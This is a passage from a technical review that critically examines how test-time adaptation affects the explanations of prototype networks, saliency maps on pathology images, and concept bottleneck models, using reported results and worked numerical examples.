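Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1, so each average has a standard error of about 0.1. ProtoTTA's overall lead of 0.03 over EATA is far too small to be meaningful. Its lead of 0.25 over the unadapted model is more substantial, but a proper test would need the score differences for each image, because every method was rated on the same images.

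The judge's overall scores correlated with PCA-W at 0.53 across all methods and 0.68 for ProtoTTA alone. Abootorabi and colleagues take this as evidence that PCA-W captures real interpretability. A simpler explanation is that both depend on whether the prediction is right. ProtoTTA's explanations averaged 3.78 overall but 4.62 when its prediction was correct, and PCA-W also tends to be higher for correct predictions. Calculating the correlation separately for correct and incorrect predictions would show how much of it remains.

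The correlation was weakest, at 0.32, for the score for whether the model used part of the bird or the background. This is expected, because PCA-W doesn't take into account what a prototype matched in the image.

Even a perfect judge of these pictures would be measuring plausibility, because the pictures do not show whether hiding the highlighted region would change the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to using human judgement to test faithfulness applies equally to a model that stands in for a human. In one of the paper's examples, the judge attributes a corrected prediction to a shift of attention from a noisy beak to the cowbird's distinctive red eye. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it by covering the eye. The required format of these comparisons also includes an "unadapted failure analysis" and an "adaptation success analysis", which could bias the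 judge towards finding an improvement.

### Prostate slides and dog photographs

In their poster for the paper, Abootorabi and colleagues report that ProtoTTA had the highest PAC and PCA-W. On the next two datasets, neither ProtoTTA nor its variant ProtoTTA+ had the highest score on either measure. ProtoTTA+ combines the prototype loss, weighted 0.7, with the ordinary entropy of the prediction, weighted 0.3.

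| Data | Method | Accuracy | PAC | PCA-W | Prediction stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate slides | Unadapted | 31.6 | 88.8 | 51.3 | 20.8 |
| | MEMO | 55.4 | 86.1 | 60.7 | 31.1 |
| | Tent | 53.8 | 84.5 | 60.9 | 22.7 |
| | SAR | 55.7 | 85.9 | 62.0 | 28.3 |
| | EATA | 55.6 | 86.2 | 61.9 | 26.6 |
| | ProtoTTA | 55.2 | 87.7 | 60.4 | 27.9 |
| | ProtoTTA+ | 55.8 | 87.4 | 59.8 | 27.2 |
| Dogs | Unadapted | 52.8 | 92.1 | 53.5 | 55.5 |
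| | Tent | 57.1 | 91.2 | 64.8 | 61.8 |
| | SAR | 42.9 | 93.8 | 35.3 | 58.0 |
| | EATA | 57.2 | 91.3 | 65.1 | 63.4 |
| | ProtoTTA+ | 57.7 | 91.2 | 64.4 | 58.6 |

On the prostate slides (SICAPv2-C), every method raised accuracy by more than 22 points and lowered PAC. The adapted models may have reached the right answers through different combinations of prototypes. Alternatively, PAC may mostly reflect the general level of the activations, which can change without affecting the predicted class. It is hard to tell which explanation is right without a shuffled baseline.

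ProtoTTA had the highest PAC of the unmixed methods here, but it updated the model on only 1.2% of the images, so the prototype loss is probably not the main source of its large gain in accuracy. This network uses batch normalisation. If all the methods recomputed the normalisation statistics from the test images, that alone could explain why they all reached about 55% accuracy. Comparing them with a model that has recomputed statistics but no gradient steps would settle this.

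The stability figures on the slides are also surprisingly low. The source model is right on 63.4% of clean slides, and the adapted models are right on about 55% of corrupted ones. If these successes were independent, both predictions would be right, and therefore agree, on 34–35% of slides. The overlap is normally larger because an easy slide tends to be easy in both versions. Yet the reported agreement is only 22.7% to 31.1%. This could happen if the models favour different classes or if the slides were mismatched.

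On the dog photographs (Stanford Dogs-C), the methods' ranking by PAC is almost the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy. SAR had the highest PAC but the lowest accuracy and PCA-W. As noted earlier, its stability is higher than its accuracy allows, so its figures should be treated with caution. PAC also varied surprisingly little with the type of corruption. The unadapted model's accuracy ranged from 37.4% with Gaussian blur to 70.8% with pixelation, but its PAC had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. PAC therefore provides little evidence about whether the original reasons have returned. EATA equalled or beat ProtoTTA+ on all three explanation measures, although ProtoTTA+ was half a point more accurate.

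### Reviews with spelling errors

The fourth test used ProtoLens, a text model whose 50 prototypes represent phrases, on Amazon reviews with added typing errors. ProtoTTA raised average accuracy from 80.8% to 81.3%, but its reported stability was 50.8%. Both this figure and the unadapted model's are below the required minimum of about 73%.

Adaptation therefore cannot be the cause. The unadapted model's PAC is also only 17.9, even though it still classifies four in five reviews correctly. In the other experiments, the unadapted models' PAC is above 88. If the evaluation compared each corrupted review with a different clean one, that would explain both the low PAC and the low agreement. This is a guess, because the guide to the code that Abootorabi and colleagues released lists a separate metrics script for the text model but does not describe how it pairs the reviews. The guide lists no evaluation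 script for the prostate slides.

The accuracy figures for the reviews are also odd. In seven of the 20 conditions, Tent and EATA have identical accuracies that correspond to a whole number of reviews out of 32 (81.3% is 26/32, for example, and 90.6% is 29/32). Accuracy should also fall as more words are corrupted, yet both methods score 87.5% with keyboard errors in 20% of words, about 85% with errors in 40%, and 90.6% with errors in 60%. Some of these results may therefore come from only 32 reviews, where a single review changes accuracy by 3.1 points. If so, ProtoTTA's half-point lead over EATA and the unadapted model is too small to trust.

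### Measures that depend on accuracy or on the loss

In most of these results, PCA-W closely follows accuracy, as expected, because it uses the true label. Across the five methods on the dog photographs, the correlation between average accuracy and average PCA-W is above 0.99, although much of this is due to SAR's low scores. On the birds, the correlation is 0.98 without Tent. PCA-W therefore adds little to what accuracy already shows about these methods.

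ProtoTTA can also raise PCA-W just by lowering its own loss. Suppose an image's three strongest prototypes have equal weights. Two belong to the true class and score 0.7 and 0.6, and the third belongs to a rival class and scores 0.65. PCA-W is then (0.7 + 0.6)/(0.7 + 0.6 + 0.65), or 0.67. If the pseudo-label is right, lowering the loss might raise the first two scores to 0.9 and 0.8. PCA-W would rise to 0.72, even if both prototypes were responding to noise in the background. If the pseudo-label is wrong and the rival's score rises to 0.85 instead, PCA-W falls to 0.60.

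This problem affects PAC less, because the loss does not refer to the clean activations and can move scores away from them. A rise in PAC is therefore better evidence of restoration than a rise in PCA-W, but ProtoTTA raised PAC on the birds and lowered it on the prostate slides.

A removal test would be more independent. Testers could use the same image before corruption, after corruption and after adaptation, and hide the region that the prototype matched each time. They would then compare the drop in the class score with the drop from hiding a random region. If the prediction depended on the eye, for example, before corruption and did so again after adaptation, that would be direct evidence that the original reason had returned.

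### What the restored prototypes mean

Even perfectly restoring the clean activations would recover only the source model's reasons, and these may differ from what the prototype pictures suggest. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, showed that a ProtoViT can classify birds accurately using prototypes taken from photographs of cars. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, trained prototype models on bird photographs after compressing the images of half the species. When they showed the models uncompressed test images of those species, similarity to the top prototype fell sharply, although the compressed and uncompressed images looked nearly the same to people. For such a model, restoring the original activations would also restore its reliance on compression artefacts. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable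 Part-Prototype Networks* attributes this kind of fragility to the gap between similarity in a network's features and similarity in the image, and proposes two scores for evaluating prototype explanations.

Hoffmann and colleagues explain that the last stage of training replaces each prototype with the features of the most similar patch in the training images, so that the picture shown to users corresponds to the vector the model uses. ProtoTTA keeps that vector but changes the layers that produce the features. The adapted model may therefore encode the pictured patch differently, and if it does, the picture no longer shows what the model compares new images with.

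Testers can check this by adding the corruption the model was adapted to to the original training image, passing that image through the adapted model and measuring how well the patch still matches its prototype. If the match is poor, the explanation shows users the wrong patch. A poor match on the clean image would not be conclusive, because a model adapted to noise might encode noisy patches as the source model encoded clean ones, which is what restoration requires.

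## Do saliency maps move when an image classifier is adapted?

Most image classifiers have no prototypes, so their users rely on saliency maps that a separate method computes from the network. Bahumanya and colleagues measured how test-time adaptation changes these maps on pathology images. Replacing the normalisation statistics of a convolutional network changed the maps a lot, but the maps of mostly frozen transformers hardly changed. Two other methods damaged the predictions or their calibration but left the maps identical, because the maps explained a decision rule that the adapted model no longer used.

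### The benchmark

The study covers 17 methods, including no adaptation, and five networks. Two networks are convolutional (ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B3) and three are vision transformers (Swin-T, ViT-B/16 and Phikon-v2, the last pretrained on pathology images). For one task, Bahumanya and colleagues trained each network to tell tumour from normal lymph-node tissue and adapted it separately to each of the five hospitals in Camelyon17, using 15,000 unlabelled patches per hospital. For the other, NCT-CRC-HE, they trained on 100,000 images of nine kinds of colorectal tissue and adapted to about 7,000 images from a different group of patients. They used seven random seeds for each convolutional network and five for each transformer, or 29 combinations of network and seed. Testing each combination with 17 methods on six sets of test data gave 2,958 runs.

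After each run, they compared the adapted model's maps with the source model's maps for the same patches. Their main attribution method was Integrated Gradients. They also used Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ (a version with higher-order gradients) and, for transformers only, attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. They measured performance by calibration error and AUC. For two classes, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen tumour patch gets a higher tumour score than a randomly chosen normal one.

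### The Explanation Stability Index

The Explanation Stability Index (ESI) averages six comparisons of the two maps:

ESI = (1/6) [SSIM + cos + ρ′ + IoU + (1 − KLₙ) + (1 − EMDₙ)]

Each term runs from 0 to 1, and identical maps score 1.

| Term | What it compares | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM (structural similarity) | Brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows | Sensitivity to local shapes and edges |
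| Cosine similarity | All pixel values together | Overall overlap, dominated by bright pixels |
| ρ′ = (ρ + 1)/2 | The order of the pixels from dim to bright | Ignores changes in brightness that keep the order |
| IoU (intersection over union) | The brightest 20% of pixels | The region that a pathologist would notice |
| KLₙ (symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence) | Each pixel's share of the total | Reacts strongly when attribution appears where there was almost none |
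| EMDₙ (earth mover's distance) | How far attribution must travel to turn one map into the other | Separates small movements from large ones |

Suppose a saliency map covers a strip of four cells and puts all its weight on the first cell. If adaptation moves the weight to the second cell, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps is 0, and so is the overlap of their brightest cells. Moving the weight to the fourth cell gives the same two results, but the earth mover's distance is three cells instead of one.

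Using several measures helps catch changes that any one of them would miss. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) studies an attribution method that divides a model's output among its input features. It finds that measures based on attribution size can indicate stability even when the top features change. But averaging several measures into one score hides which aspect of the explanation changed. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) report structural similarity, rank correlation and top-k overlap separately, and compare explanations only where the prediction stayed the same. Without that filter, a map can change simply because it now explains a different class.

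Bahumanya and colleagues rescale every map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. A map whose values all shrink to a tenth therefore counts as unchanged. But if the minimum is 0, a single new pixel twice as bright as the old maximum halves all the other rescaled values.

Unrelated maps can also have a fairly high ESI. Take two maps whose pixel values are independent, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the earlier cosine example. Their cosine is 0.92, ρ′ is 0.5, the overlap of their top fifths is about 0.11 and their structural similarity is about 0.02. These four terms contribute 0.26 to the index. The other two can add from 0 to 0.33, depending on the caps that convert the divergences to a 0-to-1 scale, so the total lies between 0.26 and 0.59. The benchmark has no random-pair baseline, so we can't tell whether an ESI of 0.48 means that much of the original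 map survived or none of it.

### Which methods moved the maps

The table gives the average ESI for eight of the methods. The mean rank runs from 1 (most stable) to 17 (least stable), and the last column gives the average change in AUC across all networks.

| Method | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B3 | Transformers | Mean rank | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAME | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.3 | 0.000 |
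| T3A | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.0 | −0.134 |
| EATA | 0.901 | 0.792 | 0.999–1.000 | 8.9 | 0.000 |
| SAR | 0.893 | 0.834 | 0.999–1.000 | 9.5 | +0.001 |
| BN-Adapt | 0.633 | 0.479 | 1.000 | 9.7 | −0.016 |
| Tent | 0.895 | 0.482 | 0.999–1.000 | 11.8 | +0.001 |
| RoTTA | 0.845 | 0.779 | 0.982–0.995 | 15.2 | −0.002 |
| CoTTA | 0.839 | 0.776 | 0.980–0.995 | 15.5 | +0.001 |

BN-Adapt, which only replaces the stored normalisation statistics, moved the maps furthest on both convolutional networks. Its ESI averaged 0.56 over the two, compared with 0.69 for Tent and 0.81 for CoTTA. Yet CoTTA and RoTTA, two continual methods, have the worst mean ranks, because ranks depend on how often a method does worse than others, not by how much. CoTTA had the lowest score on all three transformers, but it was always within 0.02 of a perfect score. BN-Adapt's mean rank of 9.7 is about what it would get by tying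 for first in every transformer run and coming last in nearly every convolutional one. A hospital that uses ResNet-50 would learn more from the ResNet-50 column than from the ranking.

On ResNet-50, ten methods, including Tent, EATA and SAR, have surprisingly similar scores, between 0.890 and 0.901, although they have different objectives and one of them adds new layers to the network. Most of the movement may therefore come from something they share, such as how the experiment handled the normalisation layers. Tent normally recomputes the same statistics as BN-Adapt, so it is odd that Tent moved the ResNet-50 maps much less than BN-Adapt did (0.895 against 0.633) but moved the EfficientNet-B3 maps equally far.

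Results with more adaptation steps raise the same suspicion. When Tent took 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps per batch, ESI was 0.890, 0.883, 0.875 and 0.864. Bahumanya and colleagues conclude that the maps move further as adaptation gets stronger. But the first step lowered the score by 0.110, and seven more lowered it by only another 0.026. Running Tent with a learning rate of zero would show how much of the first drop is unrelated to minimizing entropy. Changing the batch size had little effect.

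The continual methods moved the maps more on the colorectal images than on the lymph node images. CoTTA's average ESI was 0.868 on the colorectal images and 0.907 on the lymph node images, and RoTTA's was 0.870 and 0.909. The study attributes this to the harder nine-class colorectal task, but the tissue, the source model and the kind of shift also differed.

### Do the attribution methods agree?

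Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair*, argue that a claim about stability is invalid unless researchers check it with more than one attribution method. Bahumanya and colleagues did this by comparing their ranking under Integrated Gradients with the rankings under two versions of Grad-CAM, and found Spearman correlations of 0.56 and 0.59. They conclude that the ranking does not depend on the choice of attribution method.

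These correlations are much weaker evidence than they seem. Four of the 17 entries (no adaptation, LAME, T3A and SICL) leave the network unchanged, so they tie for first place under any attribution method. Their average rank is 2.5, and the other 13 entries average 11. Suppose two attribution methods agreed on these four and ordered the other 13 completely at random. The overall mean rank is 9, so the gap between the groups contributes

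4 × (2.5 − 9)² + 13 × (11 − 9)² = 221

out of a total squared deviation of 403. The expected correlation would then be 221/403, or 0.55, which is almost exactly what the study found. Working backwards from 0.56 and 0.59, the correlation among the 13 methods that do change the network is only about 0.03 and 0.09.

The check therefore confirms that maps stay the same when the network is unchanged, but it gives almost no evidence that attribution methods agree on which of the other adaptation methods disturb explanations most. A ranking based on Integrated Gradients may not apply to the heatmaps of a clinic that uses Grad-CAM.

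The ranking also stayed the same when the study changed the relative weights of the four similarity terms and the two divergence terms. This supports the choice of weights, but it does not resolve disagreement between attribution methods, because all the terms compare the same pairs of maps.

### Maps of a superseded decision rule

T3A had a perfect ESI while AUC fell by 0.134 and calibration error rose by 0.199. This happened because T3A changes only the classifier's final layer. *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization* divides a classifier into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a feature vector z, and a final layer, which has one weight vector ωₖ for each class k. The source model chooses the class with the highest z · ωₖ. T3A keeps the feature extractor but replaces each ωₖ with a template cₖ, then chooses the class with the highest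 z · cₖ. To build the templates, it scales the feature vectors of test images to length 1 and groups them by the class that the original final layer predicts. In each group, it discards those with the least certain predictions and averages the rest together with the original weight vector, also scaled to length 1.

Suppose a patch scores 0.6 for enlarged nuclei and 0.8 for a purple tint, and these features come from different parts of the image. The table shows how much each feature adds to the tumour score minus the healthy score under the two rules.

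| | Source rule | T3A rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour weights minus healthy weights (nuclei, tint) | (2, 0.5) | (0.1, −0.15) |
| Contribution of the nuclei | +1.2 | +0.06 |
| Contribution of the tint | +0.4 | −0.12 |
| Total | +1.6 | −0.06 |
| Prediction | Tumour, 83% confident | Healthy, 51% confident |

A map computed through the source rule assigns three-quarters of the evidence to the nuclei both before and after adaptation, so its ESI is 1. But the adapted model classifies the patch as healthy because of the tint. The map could still faithfully explain the source model's decision, but it does not explain the adapted model's. The example also suggests how T3A can harm calibration. The templates are at most 1 unit long, whatever the length of the trained weights, so replacing the weights can change the model's confidence even when the predicted class stays the same.

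Judging by the scores, the benchmark computed T3A's maps through the old rule. The new templates would have changed the gradients of the class scores and almost certainly the gradient-based maps. Bahumanya and colleagues acknowledge that perfect stability is partly expected for methods that leave the feature extractor unchanged. However, T3A's maps need not stay the same, since computing the gradients of z · cₖ instead of z · ωₖ would give maps of the rule T3A actually uses.

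LAME poses a harder problem. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, designed it to correct the output probabilities so that similar images in a batch receive similar predictions. The corrected probability of class k for image i is proportional to

qᵢₖ exp(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ p̃ⱼₖ)

where qᵢₖ is the source model's probability, wᵢⱼ measures how similar images i and j are, and p̃ⱼₖ is the current corrected probability for image j. LAME repeats this calculation until the values settle.

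Suppose the source model gives a patch a 60% chance of being tumour. Three similar patches in the batch each have a 90% chance of being healthy, and each has a similarity weight of 0.5. If the neighbours' values stay fixed, the tumour term is 0.6 × e^0.15 = 0.70 and the healthy term is 0.4 × e^1.35 = 1.54. The tumour probability falls to 31%, so the prediction changes from tumour to healthy. The other patches in the batch caused this change, and a heatmap of this patch alone cannot show their influence. A complete explanation would also have to include the neighbours and their weights.

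SICL, the remaining adaptation method with a perfect ESI, changes only the stated confidence. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains that SICL varies the average and spread of an image's early features, which the paper uses to represent the image's style, and bases the confidence on how often the predicted class stays the same. A map computed through the original network therefore still explains the choice of class, but not the new confidence.

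### Silent calibration failures

Bahumanya and colleagues define a silent calibration failure as a run in which AUC changed by less than 0.02 but calibration error rose by more than 0.05. They found 54 such runs, 31 with LAME and 20 with T3A. In these 51 LAME and T3A runs, a hospital that monitored only AUC and heatmaps would not have noticed that the model's confidence had become less reliable.

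This is a good practical warning, but it is little evidence on whether a moving map is a sign of trouble. LAME and T3A could not have moved the maps in this benchmark, however badly they performed, because they don't change the network. The 13 methods that do change it account for at most three silent failures, which is too few to show whether ESI can detect such failures.

The study's other evidence that stability is separate from performance is a correlation of only 0.089 between ESI and the change in calibration error, after adjusting for the change in AUC. But about 63% of the runs had an ESI close to 1 because they involved a transformer or a method that leaves the network unchanged, and most methods left average calibration almost unchanged. With so little variation in either quantity, we would expect a weak correlation even if large movements of the map predicted large changes in calibration.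 The divergence between maps had a correlation of 0.33 with the size of the change in AUC, so stability and performance are not completely unrelated.

The study calls its AUC condition "stable accuracy", which can also mislead, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model gives two tumour patches tumour probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and two healthy patches 0.3 and 0.2. If adaptation halves all four, their order doesn't change and AUC remains 1. But with a threshold of 0.5, the model now classifies every patch as healthy, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Some silent calibration failures may therefore also be failures of accuracy.

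An unchanged calibration error can also hide problems. Nam and colleagues tested a fixed model on 15 kinds of image corruption and compared its first and last 1,000 predictions. Calibration error was about 20% both times, but the relation between confidence and accuracy differed markedly.

Bahumanya and colleagues suggest that hospitals log ESI against a frozen copy of the source model as a label-free check. If the maps follow the old decision rule, ESI will show perfect stability for T3A and LAME on every slide. Comparing the deployed system's final predictions with the frozen copy's would reveal many of the changed decisions, also without labels.

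### Are transformers more stable?

Average ESI was 0.806 for EfficientNet-B3 and 0.898 for ResNet-50, but at least 0.997 for each transformer. Bahumanya and colleagues describe convolutional networks as more vulnerable and suggest considering this when choosing an architecture. But they allowed adaptation to change much more of the convolutional networks than of the transformers, in which they froze everything except the last normalisation blocks and the final layer.

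BN-Adapt scored perfectly on the transformers because it left the source model unchanged. Transformers of this kind use layer normalisation, which computes its mean and standard deviation separately for each input and stores neither from training, so BN-Adapt had nothing to replace.

The study attributes the transformers' stability partly to the restriction on what adaptation could change, but its results don't separate the effect of that restriction from the effect of the architecture. Researchers could separate them by adapting only the last normalisation layer of ResNet-50, or by adapting the normalisation layers throughout a transformer. ProtoTTA did something close to the second on bird photographs, and accuracy rose by eight points. If the saliency maps of a transformer adapted this way moved as far as those of a convolutional network, that would be a reason to restrict what adaptation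 can change in any architecture.

### Did adaptation have anything to fix?

Of the 13 methods that can change the network, 11 changed average AUC by 0.002 or less. BN-Adapt lowered it by 0.016 and ROID by 0.039. BN-Adapt did not change the transformers, so its loss on the convolutional networks alone must have averaged about 0.033. No method raised average AUC by more than 0.001, so the study provides little evidence about explanations when adaptation succeeds, the case that matters most to a hospital with a new scanner.

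Tent drastically changed the saliency maps of EfficientNet-B3 in the pathology benchmark, even though it did not bring its usual gain in accuracy and its average effect on calibration was close to zero. Other studies found larger effects on both measures. Eastwood and colleagues raised accuracy on Camelyon17 slides by 28 points by replacing normalisation statistics, and Nam and colleagues found that Tent tripled calibration error on noisy photographs.

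One possible reason is that the network switched to different cues that predict the label equally well. Another is that small weight changes disturbed the gradients, and therefore the maps, without changing what drives the decision. Averages could also conceal gains at some hospitals and losses at others. Bahumanya and colleagues report that the maps remained usable after adaptation, according to insertion and deletion tests, but this does not establish whether the basis for the decisions changed. Testers could check by hiding the regions that the old and new maps highlight, as Ozechi did with features in fraud detection. If both regions matter about as much as before adaptation, the maps have probably changed more than the basis for the decisions.

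A better test of successful adaptation would start with a shift that clearly harms the source model. *Histopath-C* (Vargas Hakim, Osowiechi et al., 2026) adds synthetic staining, contamination, blur and noise to pathology images, which can severely degrade image-text models. Because the corruption is synthetic, researchers would also have the clean version of every image. They would still need the other checks if accuracy improved, because *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a benchmark of image-text models, found that adaptation made them less trustworthy even as it improved accuracy.

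Clean versions would also be a better reference where the shift has already distorted the source model's map. Bahumanya and colleagues accept that some movement may be appropriate, but suggest that future methods could penalize departures from the source model's explanations. If a new stain had moved the source model's saliency from the nuclei to the background, this penalty would discourage adaptation from moving it back.

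## Do concepts keep their meaning when a concept bottleneck is adapted?

Unlike a saliency map, a concept bottleneck model explains its predictions with named concepts, such as "stripes" or "land". But if adaptation changes what the "stripes" score responds to, the model can recover its accuracy while its explanations become false. *CONDA* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the concept-bottleneck study described earlier, raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons. However, its method can change a concept's meaning without changing its name. A later study trained concept models that were 100% accurate even though some of their concept scores were badly wrong.

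### How CONDA works

CONDA adapts the linear concept model described earlier, WCφ(x) + b, by updating the concept directions C, the class weights W and the offset b while keeping the pretrained feature extractor φ fixed. Choi and colleagues distinguish low-level shifts, such as noise, which should leave the distribution of concept scores unchanged, from concept-level shifts, such as a new background, which change the concept scores but should not change the distribution of predictions. They identify three ways the model can fail and propose a remedy for each.

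| Failure | Remedy | Effect on the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise or blur distorts the concept scores | Concept-score alignment adjusts C | A score keeps its name but may measure something else |
| The old weights mislead when the mix of concepts changes | Linear-probe adaptation refits W and b | A concept may count for a different class |
| The concept list lacks something the new data require | A residual bottleneck adds new directions | Someone has to name the new concepts afterwards |

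The paper's formal test for a complete concept list is weak because it only requires that some classifier's predictions have the same distribution before and after the shift. A classifier that gave every image the same logits would pass.

The remedies need class labels, which the test images don't have. CONDA therefore creates provisional labels with two classifiers that bypass the concepts. One is a zero-shot classifier, which matches each image to text descriptions of the classes, and the other is a linear classifier trained on the source data. CONDA uses the more confident classifier's prediction as the label.

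### Changing what a score measures

Concept-score alignment uses the mean μ_y and covariance Σ_y of each class's concept scores in the source data. For a test image with scores v, it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class, which takes the spread of that class into account:

D_y = (v − μ_y)ᵀ Σ_y⁻¹ (v − μ_y)

It then adjusts C to lower the batch average of

log(D for the provisional class / average D for the other classes)

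plus a penalty, λ‖C − C_s‖², for moving away from the source directions C_s.

Suppose the "stripes" score averages 0.8 for tigers and 0 for lions, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for both. If blur lowers a tiger's score to 0.5, its squared distances from the tiger and lion averages, in standard deviations, are 9 and 25, and the loss is log(9/25), or −1.0. Raising the score to 0.7 changes the squared distances to 1 and 49 and lowers the loss to −3.9.

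But the score can rise for the wrong reason. Suppose the blurred tigers have a value of 0.5 on the feature that detects stripes. They also stand in long grass, which gives them 0.7 on a second feature that the lions lack. CONDA could restore the score to 0.8 by lengthening the stripes direction from (1, 0) to (1.6, 0). It could also change the direction to (1.20, 0.28), and a quarter of the "stripes" score would then come from grass. The squared change is 0.36 for the longer direction and only 0.12 for the mixed one, so the penalty favours the mixed one.

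Alignment has a different problem with concept-level shifts. In the source half of the Waterbirds benchmark, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water. In the target half, the backgrounds are reversed. Alignment pushes the concept scores for each class towards their earlier values, which means pushing the "land" score down when a waterbird is on land. If it succeeded, the explanation would describe the picture incorrectly.

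Alignment had little effect on Waterbirds accuracy at the chosen penalty. When Choi and colleagues used alignment alone with λ below 1, accuracy on the worse class fell almost to zero. But with all three remedies, accuracy barely depended on λ. The later steps can apparently compensate for changes in the concept directions, so accuracy is a poor guide to how strong the penalty must be to preserve their meaning. A more direct check would be to label the stripes in a few new images by hand and measure how well the "stripes" score detects them before and after adaptation.

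### Changing the weights and adding concepts

Linear-probe adaptation keeps the new concept directions and refits the weights W and bias b. It minimizes the cross-entropy −log p(ŷ | x), which is low when the model gives the provisional label ŷ a high probability. An added penalty keeps most weights small or zero, which makes the explanation shorter. If the concept scores still measure their named concepts, the new weights correctly show how each concept now affects the prediction.

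The residual bottleneck adds a few concept directions, usually five, with their own weights. Its loss is

cross-entropy + λ_sim × similarity − λ_coh × coherence

Similarity is the average cosine between each new direction and the others, so the loss penalizes duplicates. Coherence is a new concept's average score on the images that activate it most. Neither term requires a new concept to match anything a person would recognize.

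Choi and colleagues name a new concept by comparing its scores across the test images with CLIP's scores for candidate words on the same images. They accept the best match if the cosine is above 0.8. As with prototype activations, the chance level can be high. If the concept's scores averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and CLIP's scores for a word averaged 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the cosine would be about 0.89 even if the two were unrelated.

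On Waterbirds, three of the five new concepts were named "feathers", "wings" and "beak". Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that CONDA found the bird-related concepts missing from the original list. But every image contains a bird, and "bird" was one of the three search terms that supplied candidate words, so a direction that responded to nearly every image could easily get a bird-related name. Subtracting the average from both sets of scores before comparing them would be a stricter test.

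### Accuracy follows the provisional labels

Choi and colleagues tested three kinds of bottleneck. The first, a post-hoc model, learns its concept directions from separate example images. The second learns whatever directions give the best accuracy, and the third uses concepts proposed by the language model GPT-3. The table shows accuracy before and after adaptation, averaged over classes.

| Target data | Zero-shot / linear classifier | Post-hoc concepts | Learned concepts | GPT-3 concepts |
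|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 66.7 / 84.1 | 82.6 → 84.4 | 89.8 → 85.1 | 81.2 → 84.6 |
| CIFAR100-C | 51.9 / 55.3 | 51.5 → 53.9 | 72.3 → 70.8 | 52.2 → 54.8 |
| Waterbirds | 61.1 / 54.1 | 32.0 → 60.7 | 45.0 → 61.1 | 46.2 → 62.7 |
| Metashift | 94.7 / 80.4 | 84.5 → 93.7 | 90.5 → 93.8 | 83.7 → 93.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 84.6 / 93.7 | 89.7 → 91.2 | 95.0 → 92.5 | 91.8 → 93.2 |

In 14 of the 15 cases, the adapted model finished within 2.5 points of the better of the two labelling classifiers. This accounts for most of the gains and losses from adaptation. Adaptation made the learned-concept models for CIFAR10-C and Camelyon17 worse because they were already more accurate than the classifiers supplying their labels.

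The largest gain was on Waterbirds, but the unadapted post-hoc model's accuracy there was 32.0%, worse than guessing, because the backgrounds had been reversed. After adaptation, accuracy on the worse of the two classes was still only 43.0%.

CONDA does badly when the provisional labels are poor. On Metashift images with heavy noise, alignment and refitting together lowered the post-hoc model's accuracy from 89.0% to 67.6%. When Choi and colleagues supplied the true labels instead, the post-hoc model reached 97.3% on CIFAR100-C, far above its 66.0% on clean images. CONDA trains on each batch before predicting its classes, so this result mainly shows how easily the model fits the labels it is given. The adapted weights may therefore show how to combine the concept scores to reproduce the provisional labels, whether or not those labels reflect the concepts.

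The best remedy depended on the shift. Alignment alone did better than the full method on low-level shifts, and refitting the weights alone did at least as well as it on concept-level shifts. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that adapting the normalisation layers of CLIP worked much better on corrupted images than on more abstract shifts.

### Is "land" a better reason or a new shortcut?

Choi and colleagues also examined which concepts support each class in the post-hoc Waterbirds model. Land concepts supported "landbird" but not "waterbird" before adaptation, and began to support "waterbird" afterwards. Choi and colleagues conclude that the explanation now reflects the correlations in the new data, and compare the change to a person correcting the model's concepts.

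The new weights fit the target data, in which every bird on land is a waterbird, but standing on land does not make a bird a waterbird. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) distinguishes causal factors, whose relationship with the label stays the same across datasets, from non-causal factors, which make a model unreliable when the data change. By this standard, land was a shortcut before adaptation and probably still is, though it now counts toward "waterbird" instead of against it. A person correcting the model would be more likely to set the weight on land to zero than to reverse it.

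Accuracy on the target data cannot show whether a model relies on the bird or the background, because either cue predicts the label there. Even the 95.4% that the post-hoc model reached with true labels could come from either.

The sign of the weight is not conclusive either, because one concept can correct an error in another. Let s be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let l be +1 for a land background and −1 for water. Suppose two models predict "waterbird" from a "bird shape" score with weight 2 and a "land" score with weight 1. The land score measures l in both models. The bird score measures s in the first model, but in the second the background distorts it to s − 0.5l. The total is therefore 2s + l in the first model, where land counts as evidence for a waterbird, and 2s in the second, where the land weight only cancels the distortion.

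| | Accurate bird score | Distorted bird score |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird logit | 2s + l | 2(s − 0.5l) + l = 2s |
| Waterbird on land | 3 | 2 |
| Same waterbird on water | 1 | 2 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −2 |

The land concept has the same positive weight in both models, but it makes the prediction depend on the background in the first and removes that dependence in the second.

Testers could distinguish these cases by pasting the same birds onto land and water backgrounds and comparing the class scores. If "waterbird" became less likely on water, the model would be using the reversed shortcut. They could also test the adapted model on images with random backgrounds, where a model that used only the background would fall to 50% accuracy.

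In Metashift, all the new photographs of cats and dogs have shelves in the background. After adaptation, shelf concepts support both "cat" and "dog", but only the difference between their weights for the two classes affects the prediction.

### Accurate predictions from wrong concepts

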